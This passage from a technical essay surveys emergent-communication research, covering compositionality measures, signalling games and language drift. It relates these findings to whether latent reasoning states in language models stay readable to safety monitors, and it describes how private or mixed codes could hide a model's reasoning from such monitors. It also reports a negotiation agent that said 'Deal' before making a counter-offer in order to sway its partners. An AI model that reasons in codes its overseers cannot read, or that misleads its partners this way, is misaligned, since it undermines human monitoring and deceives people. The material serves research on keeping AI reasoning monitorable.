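The same obstacle affects a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a message. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each symbol in each position a score, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. In Code A, it can identify the shape perfectly using only the second symbol. In Code B, the totals for aa and bb always have the same sum as the totals for ab and ba. The probe therefore cannot place both circles above the threshold and both squares below it, so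 it gets at most three of the four objects right.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tree reconstruction error, by addition (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Objects whose colour a linear probe can read | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Objects whose shape a linear probe can read | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

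Code B fails most of these tests, even though a person can explain it in one sentence. That hardly matters with four objects, but if a code had thousands of objects and a less tidy rule, people might never find the sentence that explains it.

### What counts as a part

The measures give different results because they make different assumptions about the units of meaning. Posdis treats a symbol in a fixed position as a unit, while bosdis treats a symbol as the same unit wherever it occurs. Topsim does not need to identify the units, but it assumes that messages with similar meanings are a few edits apart, so it penalises synonyms and free word order. TRE must be given a list of the parts and the order in which to combine them.

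TRE also needs limits on the combining rule because, as Andreas points out, some rule always reduces the error to zero if every input has its own description. For Code B, the rule could define red ∗ circle as aa, red ∗ square as ab, and so on, which just lists the message for each input. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, similarly object that the textbook definition would let almost any code qualify as compositional. They use a narrower definition, naïve compositionality, in which each symbol refers to one element of the input, whatever other symbols appear beside it.

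All the measures depend on a list of attributes that somebody supplied. Suppose we describe the four objects by colour and by whether they belong to the group "red circle or blue square". Code B now has one symbol for each attribute, and its topsim is 1. The new attribute is bizarre to a person, but a network is no more likely to use "circle" unless the task or the network's design favours it. Bailey and colleagues note that networks can use features people cannot perceive and can learn compositional functions that people cannot understand. A code might therefore be compositional even if a monitor could not name any of its parts.

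### New combinations without separate parts

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether structure of this kind helps agents handle new inputs. Their sender saw an input with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and sent a message of fixed length. The receiver had to name the value of every attribute. The researchers trained the agents on 90 per cent of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. They kept only the pairs that learned more than 99.9 per cent of their training examples, and usually ran each setting ten times from different random weights.

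Agents generalised almost perfectly once there were enough possible inputs, and not only because they had more training examples. When the researchers drew 10,000 inputs from two attributes with 100 values each, the agents got 92.7 per cent of new combinations right. When they drew the same number from two attributes with 200 values each, accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent, because each value appeared with a much smaller share of its possible partners.

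The more compositional codes did not generalise better. The researchers compared test accuracy with topsim, posdis and bosdis in 141 settings and found a significant correlation with any of these measures in only four. In one setting with two attributes of 100 values each, the codes that scored above 98 per cent on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 on posdis and from 0.11 to 0.64 on topsim.

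To see how such codes worked, the researchers took two that scored above 99 per cent and gave the receivers damaged messages. Each message had three symbols, and the researchers kept the correct symbol in one position and shuffled the other two between messages.

In a code with a posdis of 0.70, the receiver could name the first attribute 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68 per cent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the relevant attribute to 100 per cent. It resolved ambiguities that the other symbols left, much as a listener uses context to work out which kind of "bank" a speaker means.

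In a code with a posdis of 0.05, the receiver could name either attribute from a single symbol at most 8 per cent of the time. Corrupting any one symbol reduced accuracy on both attributes to 31 per cent or less. The receiver understood almost every new combination, even though nobody could have compiled a dictionary of the code's individual symbols.

Of the successful codes with a posdis above 0.5, in which each position tended to have one job, 90 per cent generalised well, meaning they got more than 80 per cent of new combinations right. Many codes without this structure also generalised. On topsim, the field's most popular measure, only 11 per cent of the codes scoring above 0.5 generalised well.

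Compositional codes had a clearer advantage when new receivers had to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders whose codes already generalised, froze them, and trained new receivers from scratch. In the setting above, the correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for a different type of network. Posdis also predicted how well these receivers handled new combinations, with correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 respectively. The pattern held for most other message lengths and vocabulary sizes, but most of the correlations disappeared when messages had 12 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 50.

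The researchers also thought compositional codes were easier for people to read. This is plausible, but they based it on their own difficulty in analysing the entangled codes and did not test it with readers.

### A code that suits the task

Kharitonov and Baroni explained how structure and generalisation can come apart by writing the codes themselves. Their inputs were pairs of numbers, each with 31 possible values. One code sent the two numbers as they were. The other sent their difference and their sum, starting again from zero whenever the result passed 30, as a clock does after twelve:

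first symbol = (*x* − *y*) mod 31

second symbol = (*x* + *y*) mod 31

The input (20, 15) becomes (5, 4), since 20 + 15 = 35, which exceeds 31 by 4. The pair of symbols identifies the input exactly, but the 5 alone gives no information about *x*, because every value of *x* produces a 5 with some *y*. The second symbol of Code B works in the same way with only two values.

New receivers then learned one of two tasks. They had to output either the original numbers or the difference and the sum. The results for one type of receiver were almost perfectly symmetrical:

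| | Task: output the two numbers | Task: output the difference and the sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Code sends the two numbers** | Learned in 5.3 passes, 97% correct on new inputs | Learned in 20.1 passes, 6% correct on new inputs |
| **Code sends the difference and the sum** | Learned in 20.1 passes, 8% correct on new inputs | Learned in 5.5 passes, 97% correct on new inputs |

On a third task, which scrambled the numbers in another way, receivers got no new inputs right with either code. So a code helps a receiver generalise when it makes the required output easy to compute. A compositional code does this when the required output is the list of attributes, which may explain why new receivers had an advantage with such codes in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues.

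A second experiment is closer to the case of vectors inside a language model. The sender described points on a plane, using a grid that was either upright or turned by 45 degrees. On the turned grid, each symbol depended on both coordinates, so the code was no longer naïvely compositional. Receivers learned the two codes about equally well, because the last layer of a typical network can easily undo a rotation. Similarly, the individual entries of a hidden state may have no clear meaning even when a weighted sum of them recovers something meaningful. A linear probe would find this information, which a monitor that inspected the entries one at a time would miss.

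### Objections to the tests and the measures

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected that the test was too easy because training included 90 per cent of combinations, so the agents had seen every value in dozens of them. The researchers therefore made one value, zero, rare. Only three of the 199 pairs containing a zero appeared in training, and the agents had to handle the rest.

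Networks of the usual design got 91 per cent of ordinary new combinations right but essentially none of the new pairs with a zero. A modified design, which the researchers chose because it favours compositional solutions, averaged 98 per cent on the ordinary combinations and 42 per cent on the pairs with a zero. Its codes also scored higher on two measures of compositionality, posdis (0.71 against 0.32) and topsim (0.83 against 0.53). No code that scored low on both measures succeeded on the pairs with a zero, and many codes with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality was necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had found.

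This is the strongest evidence that structure matters when a test moves far enough from training. But all the successes came from the modified design, so it is hard to separate the effect of the codes from that of the networks. The same paper also tested receivers on perfectly regular codes written by hand. Receivers of the usual design got only 44 per cent of the new pairs with a zero right, while the modified receivers got practically all of them, which suggests that a regular code is of limited use if the network cannot exploit it.

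Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, blamed the measures. If invented codes had no structure, they asked, how could agents communicate about thousands of new inputs? Natural languages have synonyms, words with several meanings, flexible word order and forms that express two things at once, and all of these lower a code's scores. They measured each kind of variation separately. For synonymy, they took the entropy of the symbols that can express a given concept and divided it by the largest value it could have:

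synonymy = *H*(symbol | concept) / log(number of symbols)

A variation score of 0 means that the code always expresses a concept in the same way, and 1 means that any symbol is equally likely. Conklin's *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports average variation of 0.69 in the largest networks, compared with 0.99 for a random code and 0.03 for a perfectly regular one. Posdis was only 0.08, yet the agents got 81 per cent of their hardest new inputs right. Regular codes generalised better early in training, but the difference disappeared once all the codes had become regular enough. Even the perfectly regular code scored only 0.62 on topsim, so a middling topsim score is weak evidence that a code is irregular.

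These results make it unlikely that the codes were arbitrary. The claim that they were compositional is weaker, because Conklin and Smith treated generalisation itself as the sign of compositionality, so by definition the two always occur together. A monitor needs to find the parts of a code, and knowing that some regularity must exist is not enough to find them.

The measures also miss forms of compositionality that are common in human language. A blue circle is both blue and a circle, but a good cook is good at cooking and not necessarily good in other ways. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven measures on nine constructed codes, including one that had no word for a circle and expressed it as "not a box". Only TRE gave good scores to all the codes that were compositional in these subtler ways. When the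 combining rule was a small neural network, however, TRE also gave good scores to random codes, a problem Andreas had predicted.

Some later work avoids relying on these scores. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, trained a model to combine messages for two concepts into a message for both, as the English word "and" does, and tested it on new pairs. They also found that agents trained to pick out single objects did poorly when they had to communicate about whole categories, which suggests that their messages were based on accidental patterns in the images.

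Two papers from 2026 report structure and generalisation rising together. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) first taught agents a list of vectors, one for each basic concept, using groups of images that shared a single concept. The agents then described new images by combining entries from the list. Accuracy and compositionality were perfect on several datasets, and in some cases the agents needed no further training to describe new combinations. But the researchers had chosen the concepts and set the length of each message to match the number of concepts in it. Because the agents had the right parts from the start, their success does not suggest that other agents that generalise have found the same parts.

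*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) divided the observations among several senders. With two senders, 54 per cent of runs produced compositional codes, and accuracy on new inputs averaged 79.3 per cent. With four, every run produced them, and accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four had together produced compositional codes in only 35 per cent of runs, but its accuracy was 87.1 per cent, higher than that of the two senders. Even in this study, then, a design that generalised better did not always produce compositional codes more often.

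### Latent states that solve new problems

A model that reasons in latent states and solves problems it has never seen must be passing something useful from one step to the next. If the results on invented codes carry over, this success is no evidence that the states break down into parts a monitor could name. The model's next step is like the original receiver, which trained with the sender and can use whatever code they settled on. A monitor is like a new receiver, which has to interpret that code without having trained with the sender.

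In the problem about three boxes of a dozen eggs with five broken, a person checking the reasoning would like to find 36 in one part of the latent state and 5 in another, but the model needs only their difference. As in the experiment by Kharitonov and Baroni, a state that already mixes the two numbers could be more useful for the next step than one that keeps them apart. A mixed state would work equally well for other numbers of boxes and eggs, so testing the model on new problems would not reveal which kind of state it uses.

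Measuring structure directly is also harder for latent states than it was for coloured shapes. TRE works on vectors, and Andreas used it on those that a small language system had learned for two-word phrases. Phrases such as "application form" were easier to rebuild from their words than phrases such as "nest egg". Phrases with higher error tended to be those that people judged less compositional, but the correlation was weak (−0.34). *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the same idea to language models, using each phrase's grammar to divide it into parts, but latent states have no known grammar. SIM-CoT comes closest to supplying one because it pairs each state with a written step such as "3 × 12 = 36". A researcher could test whether the state for that step can be built from vectors for its numbers and its operation.

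Even if the prediction is right, latent states may still be readable. A monitor looking for one warning sign may not need to decode the rest, just as a probe can read colour from Code B without being able to read shape. Training a new network to recover the written steps from the states would be a more relevant test than performance on new problems. If the results of Chaabouni and colleagues carry over, the network should learn faster from states with separable parts. But it would need examples of states paired with the correct steps, and nobody can be sure what those are in a model trained only on its final answers.

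## What makes a learned code compositional

Agents can win a game, and even handle new inputs, with a code that has no separable parts. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that make compositional codes more likely. They have limited what agents can say and remember, replaced their partners during training, and divided the work between several senders. If the same conditions are missing when a language model passes vectors to itself, we have less reason to expect its latent states to have parts a monitor could name.

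### Small vocabularies and short memories

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a question-and-answer game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees an object, such as a green dotted square. The questioner cannot see it but must report two of its attributes, and only the questioner knows which two. The agents exchange single symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner names the two values. Both agents gain 1 point if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise.

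The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three versions of the game, the agents learned the training objects perfectly, but their results on new objects differed widely:

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer's memory | Both values right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept between rounds | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept between rounds | 38.5% |
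| 3 | 4 | Erased after each round | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. The agents had no agreed pair for objects they had never seen, so they usually failed on them.

The answerer had twelve symbols, enough to give each of the twelve attribute values its own. Two answers could form 144 combinations, but the answerer needed only 16 of them once it knew which two attributes to describe. The questioner used its first question to indicate those attributes, and the answerer used both answers together to pick out a pair of values. The second answer meant nothing without the first, much like the second symbol in Code B.

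With four symbols and no memory, the answerer could not tell one round from the other, so its answer could depend only on the object and the current question. Each question came to stand for one attribute, and each answer for a value of that attribute. After the colour question, for example, symbol 1 always meant blue. Because the researchers reduced the vocabulary and erased the memory at the same time, the result does not show how much each change contributed. The test was also small, with about 13 new objects.

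A compositional code saves memory but can need longer messages. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* with objects that come in five shapes and five colours. Numbering the 25 objects takes 5 binary digits, while encoding shape and colour separately takes 3 digits each, or 6 in total. With the separate encoding, the agents have to remember only 10 entries instead of 25.

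Their experiment used a million objects, with six attributes of ten values each, and messages of 19 to 25 binary digits. Twenty digits are enough to number the objects, but a perfectly compositional code, which describes each attribute separately, needs four digits per attribute, or 24 in total. No network succeeded with 20 digits or fewer. Larger networks could succeed with fewer than 24, which is possible only if the code mixes attributes.

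Resnick and colleagues also tested networks of up to about 1.5 million weights and found no size at which the networks typically memorised the training examples instead of learning the structure. They had expected very large networks to memorise, but only one network did, getting every training example right and every validation example wrong.

A small vocabulary can encourage a compositional code, but a tight limit on the whole message can make one impossible. In their survey, Bailey and colleagues consider it clearly necessary for the vocabulary to be smaller than the number of meanings, so that agents have to reuse symbols. They also cite Denamganaï and Walker (2020), who found that allowing longer messages helped compositionality, while allowing more symbols generally hurt it.

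Rewarding agents for economical codes has had mixed results. Mordatch and Abbeel gave agents a bonus for favouring symbols they had already used often, and the codes became more compositional. Luna and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged both long messages and varied symbols, and their agents did worse on new combinations of shape and colour. Bailey and colleagues think the pressure to be brief probably explains the difference.

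### New receivers

A sender that always has the same partner can use any code the partner has learned. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested what happens when the partner keeps changing. They first checked whether compositional codes are easier to teach. They wrote a perfectly regular code for 32 coloured shapes, then made 100 irregular ones by shuffling which message went with which object. New receivers learned the regular code much faster.

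In the main experiment, a sender described each of the same 32 objects with two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and a receiver picked the object from five candidates. Every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the receiver with an untrained one, until the sender had worked with 50 receivers. For comparison, another sender kept one receiver for all 300,000 steps. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

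Both versions ended with success rates of around 97 per cent. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 on average with replacements and fell to 0.51 with a single receiver. The gap is modest, given that the regular code scored 1 and the shuffled ones averaged 0.13. But as training went on, new receivers also learned the code faster in the version with replacements and more slowly in the single-receiver version, even though the agents in the latter had been communicating well since about step 6,000.

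Replacing receivers all at once seems to matter more for the regularity of a code than the number of receivers. Li and Bowling gave the sender two or ten receivers and replaced them at staggered times, so that some were always experienced. Similarity reached 0.57 with two receivers and about 0.56 with ten, slightly below the result with one. When they replaced all ten simultaneously, it returned to 0.59. Li and Bowling suggest that this sudden disruption makes the sender vary its symbols more, giving it a chance to move to a better code. Population size may still have a small effect, since without any replacements similarity fell with one or two receivers but rose slightly with ten.

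Other researchers replace the sender too, so the code has to pass from one generation to the next. This method, called iterated learning, comes from research on how human languages evolve. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) applies it to neural networks. As Bailey and colleagues describe it, new agents first learn from the previous generation, then develop the code further by playing the game. Replacing both agents produced more compositional codes than replacing only the receiver.

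Iterated learning does not produce compositional codes with every kind of input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents had to communicate how many objects of each of two kinds there were. Highly compositional codes came to dominate over the generations when the agents saw images or received the two numbers as separate parts of the input. Such codes did not develop when the input was in a format called a "bag". So compositionality depends on the form of the input as well as the pressure to be learnable, because the form affects which codes a network can learn easily.

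### Dividing the message between senders

The most striking result comes from *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*. Every run with four senders produced a compositional code, but only about a third of the runs with one sender did. The senders watched simulated balls slide down a ramp and bounce. When there were four senders, each saw only part of the video. A receiver had to judge which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction.

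The single sender had less capacity than the four senders combined, although the researcher meant them to match. It chose four symbols from a vocabulary of five, which gives 625 possible messages, while the four senders chose two symbols each, which gives 390,625 combinations. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the observations and how much from having more possible messages. The four senders still developed a compositional code in every run when the researcher assigned video frames to them at random, so the effect did not depend on one sender seeing the slide and another the bounce.

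New receivers helped here too. The standard training replaced all the receivers every 40 passes through the data. Without these replacements, the share of two-sender runs with compositional codes fell from 54 to 20 per cent.

Some of these results carried over to real video of falling objects, in which the agents compared mass and bounciness. The code was compositional in nine of ten runs with four senders, three with two senders, and two with one sender. Accuracy on both properties together stayed between 51 and 55 per cent in all three cases. Dividing the message gave the code more structure but did not make the agents better at the task, so training on task success alone would have done little to favour that structure.

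### A private vocabulary inside a language model

All these agents were small networks that started with no language. The nearest equivalent inside a language model is Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which IBM researchers introduced in *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026). They added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, B and AA but no meanings. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens instead of reasoning in English.

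Since the tokens start out meaningless, the model first goes through a warm-up that repeats two steps three times.

1. The program lines up a question, its written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the question and the solution, but the answer can draw only on the question and the abstract tokens. Anything the answer gets from the written solution must therefore pass through the positions of the abstract tokens. The program picks these tokens at random the first time, and the model picks them after that.
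2. The program takes the written solution away. The model produces abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model tries several strings of tokens and answers for each question, and another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 10. If attempt *k* scores *R*ₖ, its advantage is

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores + ε)

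where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, including the abstract tokens that led to them. No part of this process rewards tokens for being understandable.

The researchers compared the result with the same model, Qwen3-8B, trained to reason in writing:

| Test | Written reasoning: score | Written reasoning: tokens | Abstract tokens: score | Abstract tokens: tokens |
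|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The warm-up was essential, since a version that went straight to reinforcement learning scored 82.0, slightly below the original model's 82.4.

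The token counts include the answer as well as the reasoning, which matters most for AIME. The model could write at most 128 abstract tokens, so at least 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary output. On the hardest problems, the model probably moved much of its working into the answer, where a monitor could still read it.

On easier problems, a model that uses abstract tokens may leave no readable reasoning. One problem is to count the five-digit numbers that are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. The model that reasons in words counts 597 numbers ending in 0 and 519 ending in 5, and adds them to get 1,116. The model with abstract tokens writes a string of labels and then gives 1,116 with no explanation, so a monitor can check the answer but not how the model found it.

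### Word-like statistics without a dictionary

During reinforcement learning, the model came to use one abstract token far more than the others, and the frequencies of the rest fell off roughly as a power law. Words in human languages follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses some tokens for common ideas and others for rarer ones.

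That may be right, but we can't tell from frequencies what the ideas are. If someone replaced each distinct word in a book with its own random number, the frequencies would stay the same but the book would be unreadable. Uneven use is also weak evidence that the tokens are useful. The version without a warm-up also came to use some tokens more than others, though in a less word-like pattern, and it scored no better than the original model.

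Ramji and colleagues have better evidence that order matters. When they shuffled the abstract tokens before the model answered, its score on MATH-500 fell from 90.6 to 82.8. A model trained on answers alone, with no reasoning of either kind, scored 85.8, so shuffled tokens were worse than no tokens. They describe this sensitivity to order as evidence of compositional behaviour, but order can also matter in a code that isn't compositional. Shuffling the digits of a telephone number ruins it, even though no digit stands for a part of the person it reaches. To show that the code is compositional, researchers would need to find tokens or groups of tokens that make the same contribution in different problems.

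Even a complete dictionary of the 64 tokens might not be enough to understand the model's reasoning. A string of 128 of these tokens can carry at most 768 bits, but when the model writes the answer, it can also use the cached vectors at each token's position, which may hold results of its calculations that the token does not reveal. The same is true of written reasoning, although its words also have ordinary meanings.

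Compared with the agents in the signalling games, this model has a small vocabulary and a limit on length, two of the conditions that could encourage it to reuse symbols. But it remembers the question and all the earlier tokens, so a token can mean different things in different places, as the answerer's twelve symbols did in Kottur and colleagues' game. The same network also always writes and reads the tokens.

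### Vectors with a single reader

A model such as Coconut, which passes its hidden states directly from one step to the next, lacks even the small vocabulary of reusable symbols. Each hidden state can hold far more information than the next step is likely to need. Later steps can also consult the question and the earlier states, so a state need not make sense alone. Training adjusts how the model writes and reads the states together throughout, and never introduces a new reader.

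The study of balls on a ramp suggests that this joint training could make codes less compositional. Its agents normally saw the videos through an image-recognition network with fixed weights. When that network trained along with the sender, accuracy on new combinations fell from 78.0 to 67.8 per cent, and the share of runs with compositional codes fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The adjustable network fitted the training examples better, apparently by avoiding the need for structured messages. In a latent-reasoning model, every layer that contributes to a state can usually adjust in this way.

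If the comparison holds, latent states will often mix quantities that a person would keep separate. They may also become harder for a new reader to learn as training continues, as happened to the codes of senders with permanent partners in Li and Bowling's work. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a model at several points in training and measuring how quickly a new network learns to recover the written steps from each copy's states.

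The width of the channel supports this prediction less than it might appear to. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, a compositional code needed more room than a mixed one, and networks with room to spare often learned the compositional code. A vector has plenty of room, so a model that passes vectors to itself can keep quantities separate, but little in its training requires it to.

### Noise, regularisation and quantised messages

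Training can impose some of the missing pressures toward compositionality without using words or changing partners. Bailey and colleagues report that Kuciński and colleagues made codes more compositional by adding noise to the messages, although too much noise made them less compositional. Noise also led Foerster's agents to use well-separated signals. A latent state that must remain usable despite noise cannot depend on the exact value of every entry.

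Regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely, can also help. A game can fail because the sender's message is uninformative or because the receiver misunderstands it. Rita and colleagues separated these two causes and found that receivers quickly adapt too closely to the messages they see in training, and that limiting this makes codes more compositional. Replacing receivers worked best, but some ordinary techniques also helped, including weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and layer normalisation, which keeps its activations within a steady range. Developers routinely use both when they train language models, so latent reasoning develops under some of these pressures.

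The study of physical properties includes a comparison between symbols and vectors. In a version with colliding balls and four senders, the researcher replaced each symbol with five numbers between −1 and 1. Accuracy stayed about the same. To measure structure, the researcher erased one part of the message at a time and checked whether the receiver became worse at judging one property but not the other. On this measure of selectivity, symbols scored 0.807 and vectors 0.722. Training also collapsed in 5 of the 20 runs with vectors but in none with symbols.

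This is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic prediction, because most of the structure survived the change to vectors. But the message was still divided between four senders, and the receivers still changed during training. Neither is true of Coconut, whose vectors also contain far more than the 40 numbers that the four senders transmitted in total.

Quantised communication is a compromise between vectors and symbols. In the version that Carmeli and colleagues used, the sender computes a vector *z*, and the program replaces it with the nearest vector *w* from a learned list, called a codebook. An extra term in the training error keeps the two close:

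codebook error = ‖sg[*z*] − *w*‖² + β‖*z* − sg[*w*]‖²

The notation sg[ ] means that the program treats what is inside the brackets as fixed when it computes the gradient. The first part of the error therefore moves the codebook entry towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the vector towards the entry. The number β sets the balance between them. For the rest of the training error, the gradient passes through the replacement unchanged.

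A developer could treat latent states in the same way. If a model had to choose each state from a list of a few hundred, a monitor could count how often each one appeared and compare the problems in which it appeared. That would be an improvement over vectors that never repeat exactly. But Carmeli and colleagues stress that making messages discrete is not enough to make them compositional. Their agents succeeded with a codebook of concepts that the researchers had chosen. Abstract Chain-of-Thought shows that a language model can reason with a short list of discrete tokens that a monitor cannot interpret.

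None of these techniques is guaranteed to have an effect in a model the size of Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Bailey and colleagues found that most of the senders in their survey had fewer than 5.6 million weights, the size of an image-recognition model designed for mobile phones. They also repeat Chaabouni and colleagues' warning that methods that work on toy problems may do nothing, or even do harm, in more realistic ones.

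SIM-CoT is a practical place to try the most successful method, Li and Bowling's introduction of new receivers. It already trains the latent states to be readable by a separate decoder. But it uses the same decoder throughout training, so the model and decoder could develop a code that other decoders can't read. The closest equivalent to Li and Bowling's method would be to replace the decoder with an untrained one every few thousand steps.

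## Drift from human language

The agents in the signalling games started with no language. A language model starts with English, so a closer comparison is with networks that first learned a human language and were then trained to succeed at a task. Language drift occurs when a model's messages move away from human usage during that second stage. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes an early case, in which agents talked to each other to identify an object in a picture. Training made them more successful, but their language drifted. Changing the reward made their messages easier to interpret but did not solve the problem.

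### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick a picture of a child with a red kite over one of the same child with a ball. An English speaker might say "The child is holding a red kite." Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three ways a trained speaker can drift from such a sentence.

- **Structural drift** is the loss of grammar and fluency: "Child child kite red red hold."
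- **Semantic drift** is a change in what words refer to: "The teacher is holding a red kite," from a speaker that now uses "teacher" for children.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what a person would understand from a message and what the trained partner understands: "The child is outdoors." This is true of both pictures, but the listener has learned that the speaker says it only about the one with the kite.

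Anyone can spot the first kind of drift. Readers can miss the second in a fluent sentence, but those who can see the picture will notice that there is no teacher in it. Even they can miss the third when the sentence is also true.

The researchers measured each kind differently. For structural drift, they took the log probability that an ordinary language model gives the message. For semantic drift, they used a model that also sees the target picture. In both cases, a lower value means more drift. Pragmatic drift has no such automatic measure, so they compared listeners:

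pragmatic drift ≈ trained partner's success rate − human listeners' success rate

This is only a rough measure, because people can also fail when a message is ungrammatical or wrong. To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers had to rule out the other two kinds of drift.

### Why success does not preserve English

A reward for success depends on what the receiver does, and the wording matters only through that. If the sender sees *o* and sends *s*(*o*), and the receiver responds with *r*(*s*(*o*)), the reward is *R*(*o*, *r*(*s*(*o*))). Now let π be any swap of messages, such as exchanging "child" and "teacher" everywhere. If the sender applies the swap and the receiver reverses it, the receiver ends up doing exactly what it did before:

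*r*(π⁻¹(π(*s*(*o*)))) = *r*(*s*(*o*))

The reward is therefore the same. The symmetry in the lantern example applies here too, since English is one of a vast number of codes that would work equally well.

That explains why nothing pulls the agents back to English, but not why they leave it. Two agents trained separately will misread each other in places, and a sender can get more reward by adapting to its partner's mistakes. Some parts of English also add no reward. The word "the" rarely changes which picture a listener picks, so training does little to preserve it. Training is also noisy, and random changes can accumulate unless the reward penalizes them.

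Semantic and pragmatic drift usually need a receiver that can learn the new meanings, but structural drift doesn't. For example, if the receiver already ignores "the", the sender can drop it without changing how the receiver interprets the message.

### Haggling over hats

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own secret values for the items, which added up to 10 points. The two agents bargained in English, then separately reported the deal, and both scored zero if their reports differed. The agents first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations, then practised negotiating for points.

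When both agents learned during practice, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one agent, which imitated people, and trained only the other. After every four updates aimed at scoring more points, they gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues. With these precautions its English changed little, and its perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that even this rise may reflect different bargaining choices.

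The agent still became specialised to its partner. It beat the frozen imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. An agent with no practice scored 4.7 against people and reached a deal with them in 77 per cent of negotiations, compared with 67 per cent for the practised agent. Agents trained for points tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the imitator than on people.

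The strongest agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. It sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such words usually came near the end, and the other side rarely kept bargaining after them, so the agent's simulations probably predicted that they would help get its offer accepted. Human partners found this frustrating. The sentences were good English, but the agent was no longer using "deal" to signal acceptance. Freezing the partner had not prevented this pragmatic drift, because the agent could still learn to exploit the way the frozen partner responded.

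### English between French and German

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there are many reasonable things to say. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) instead used a task with a known right answer at every step. One agent translated a French picture caption into English, and a second agent, which saw only the English, translated it into German. Both agents could already translate when joint training began.

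The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second agent gave to the correct German caption. Nobody scored the English during training, but the researchers compared it afterwards with a correct English caption. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference.

They also tried adding two terms to the reward:

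reward = log *p*(German | English) + β₁ log *p*(English) + β₂ log *p*(picture | English)

The second term comes from an ordinary language model and favours plausible English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures, and it favours English that fits what the caption describes. Tying words to something outside language is called grounding. β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts.

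| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None after the agents learned to translate | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, rewarded for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, with picture matching | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| The same, with a language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, with both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without the extra terms, the German improved by 8 points while the English fell by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second agent had learned to read this message and still produced the German word for "man", even though the English word was missing.

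One model began to call children punks, using "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents must have settled on this private convention during joint training.

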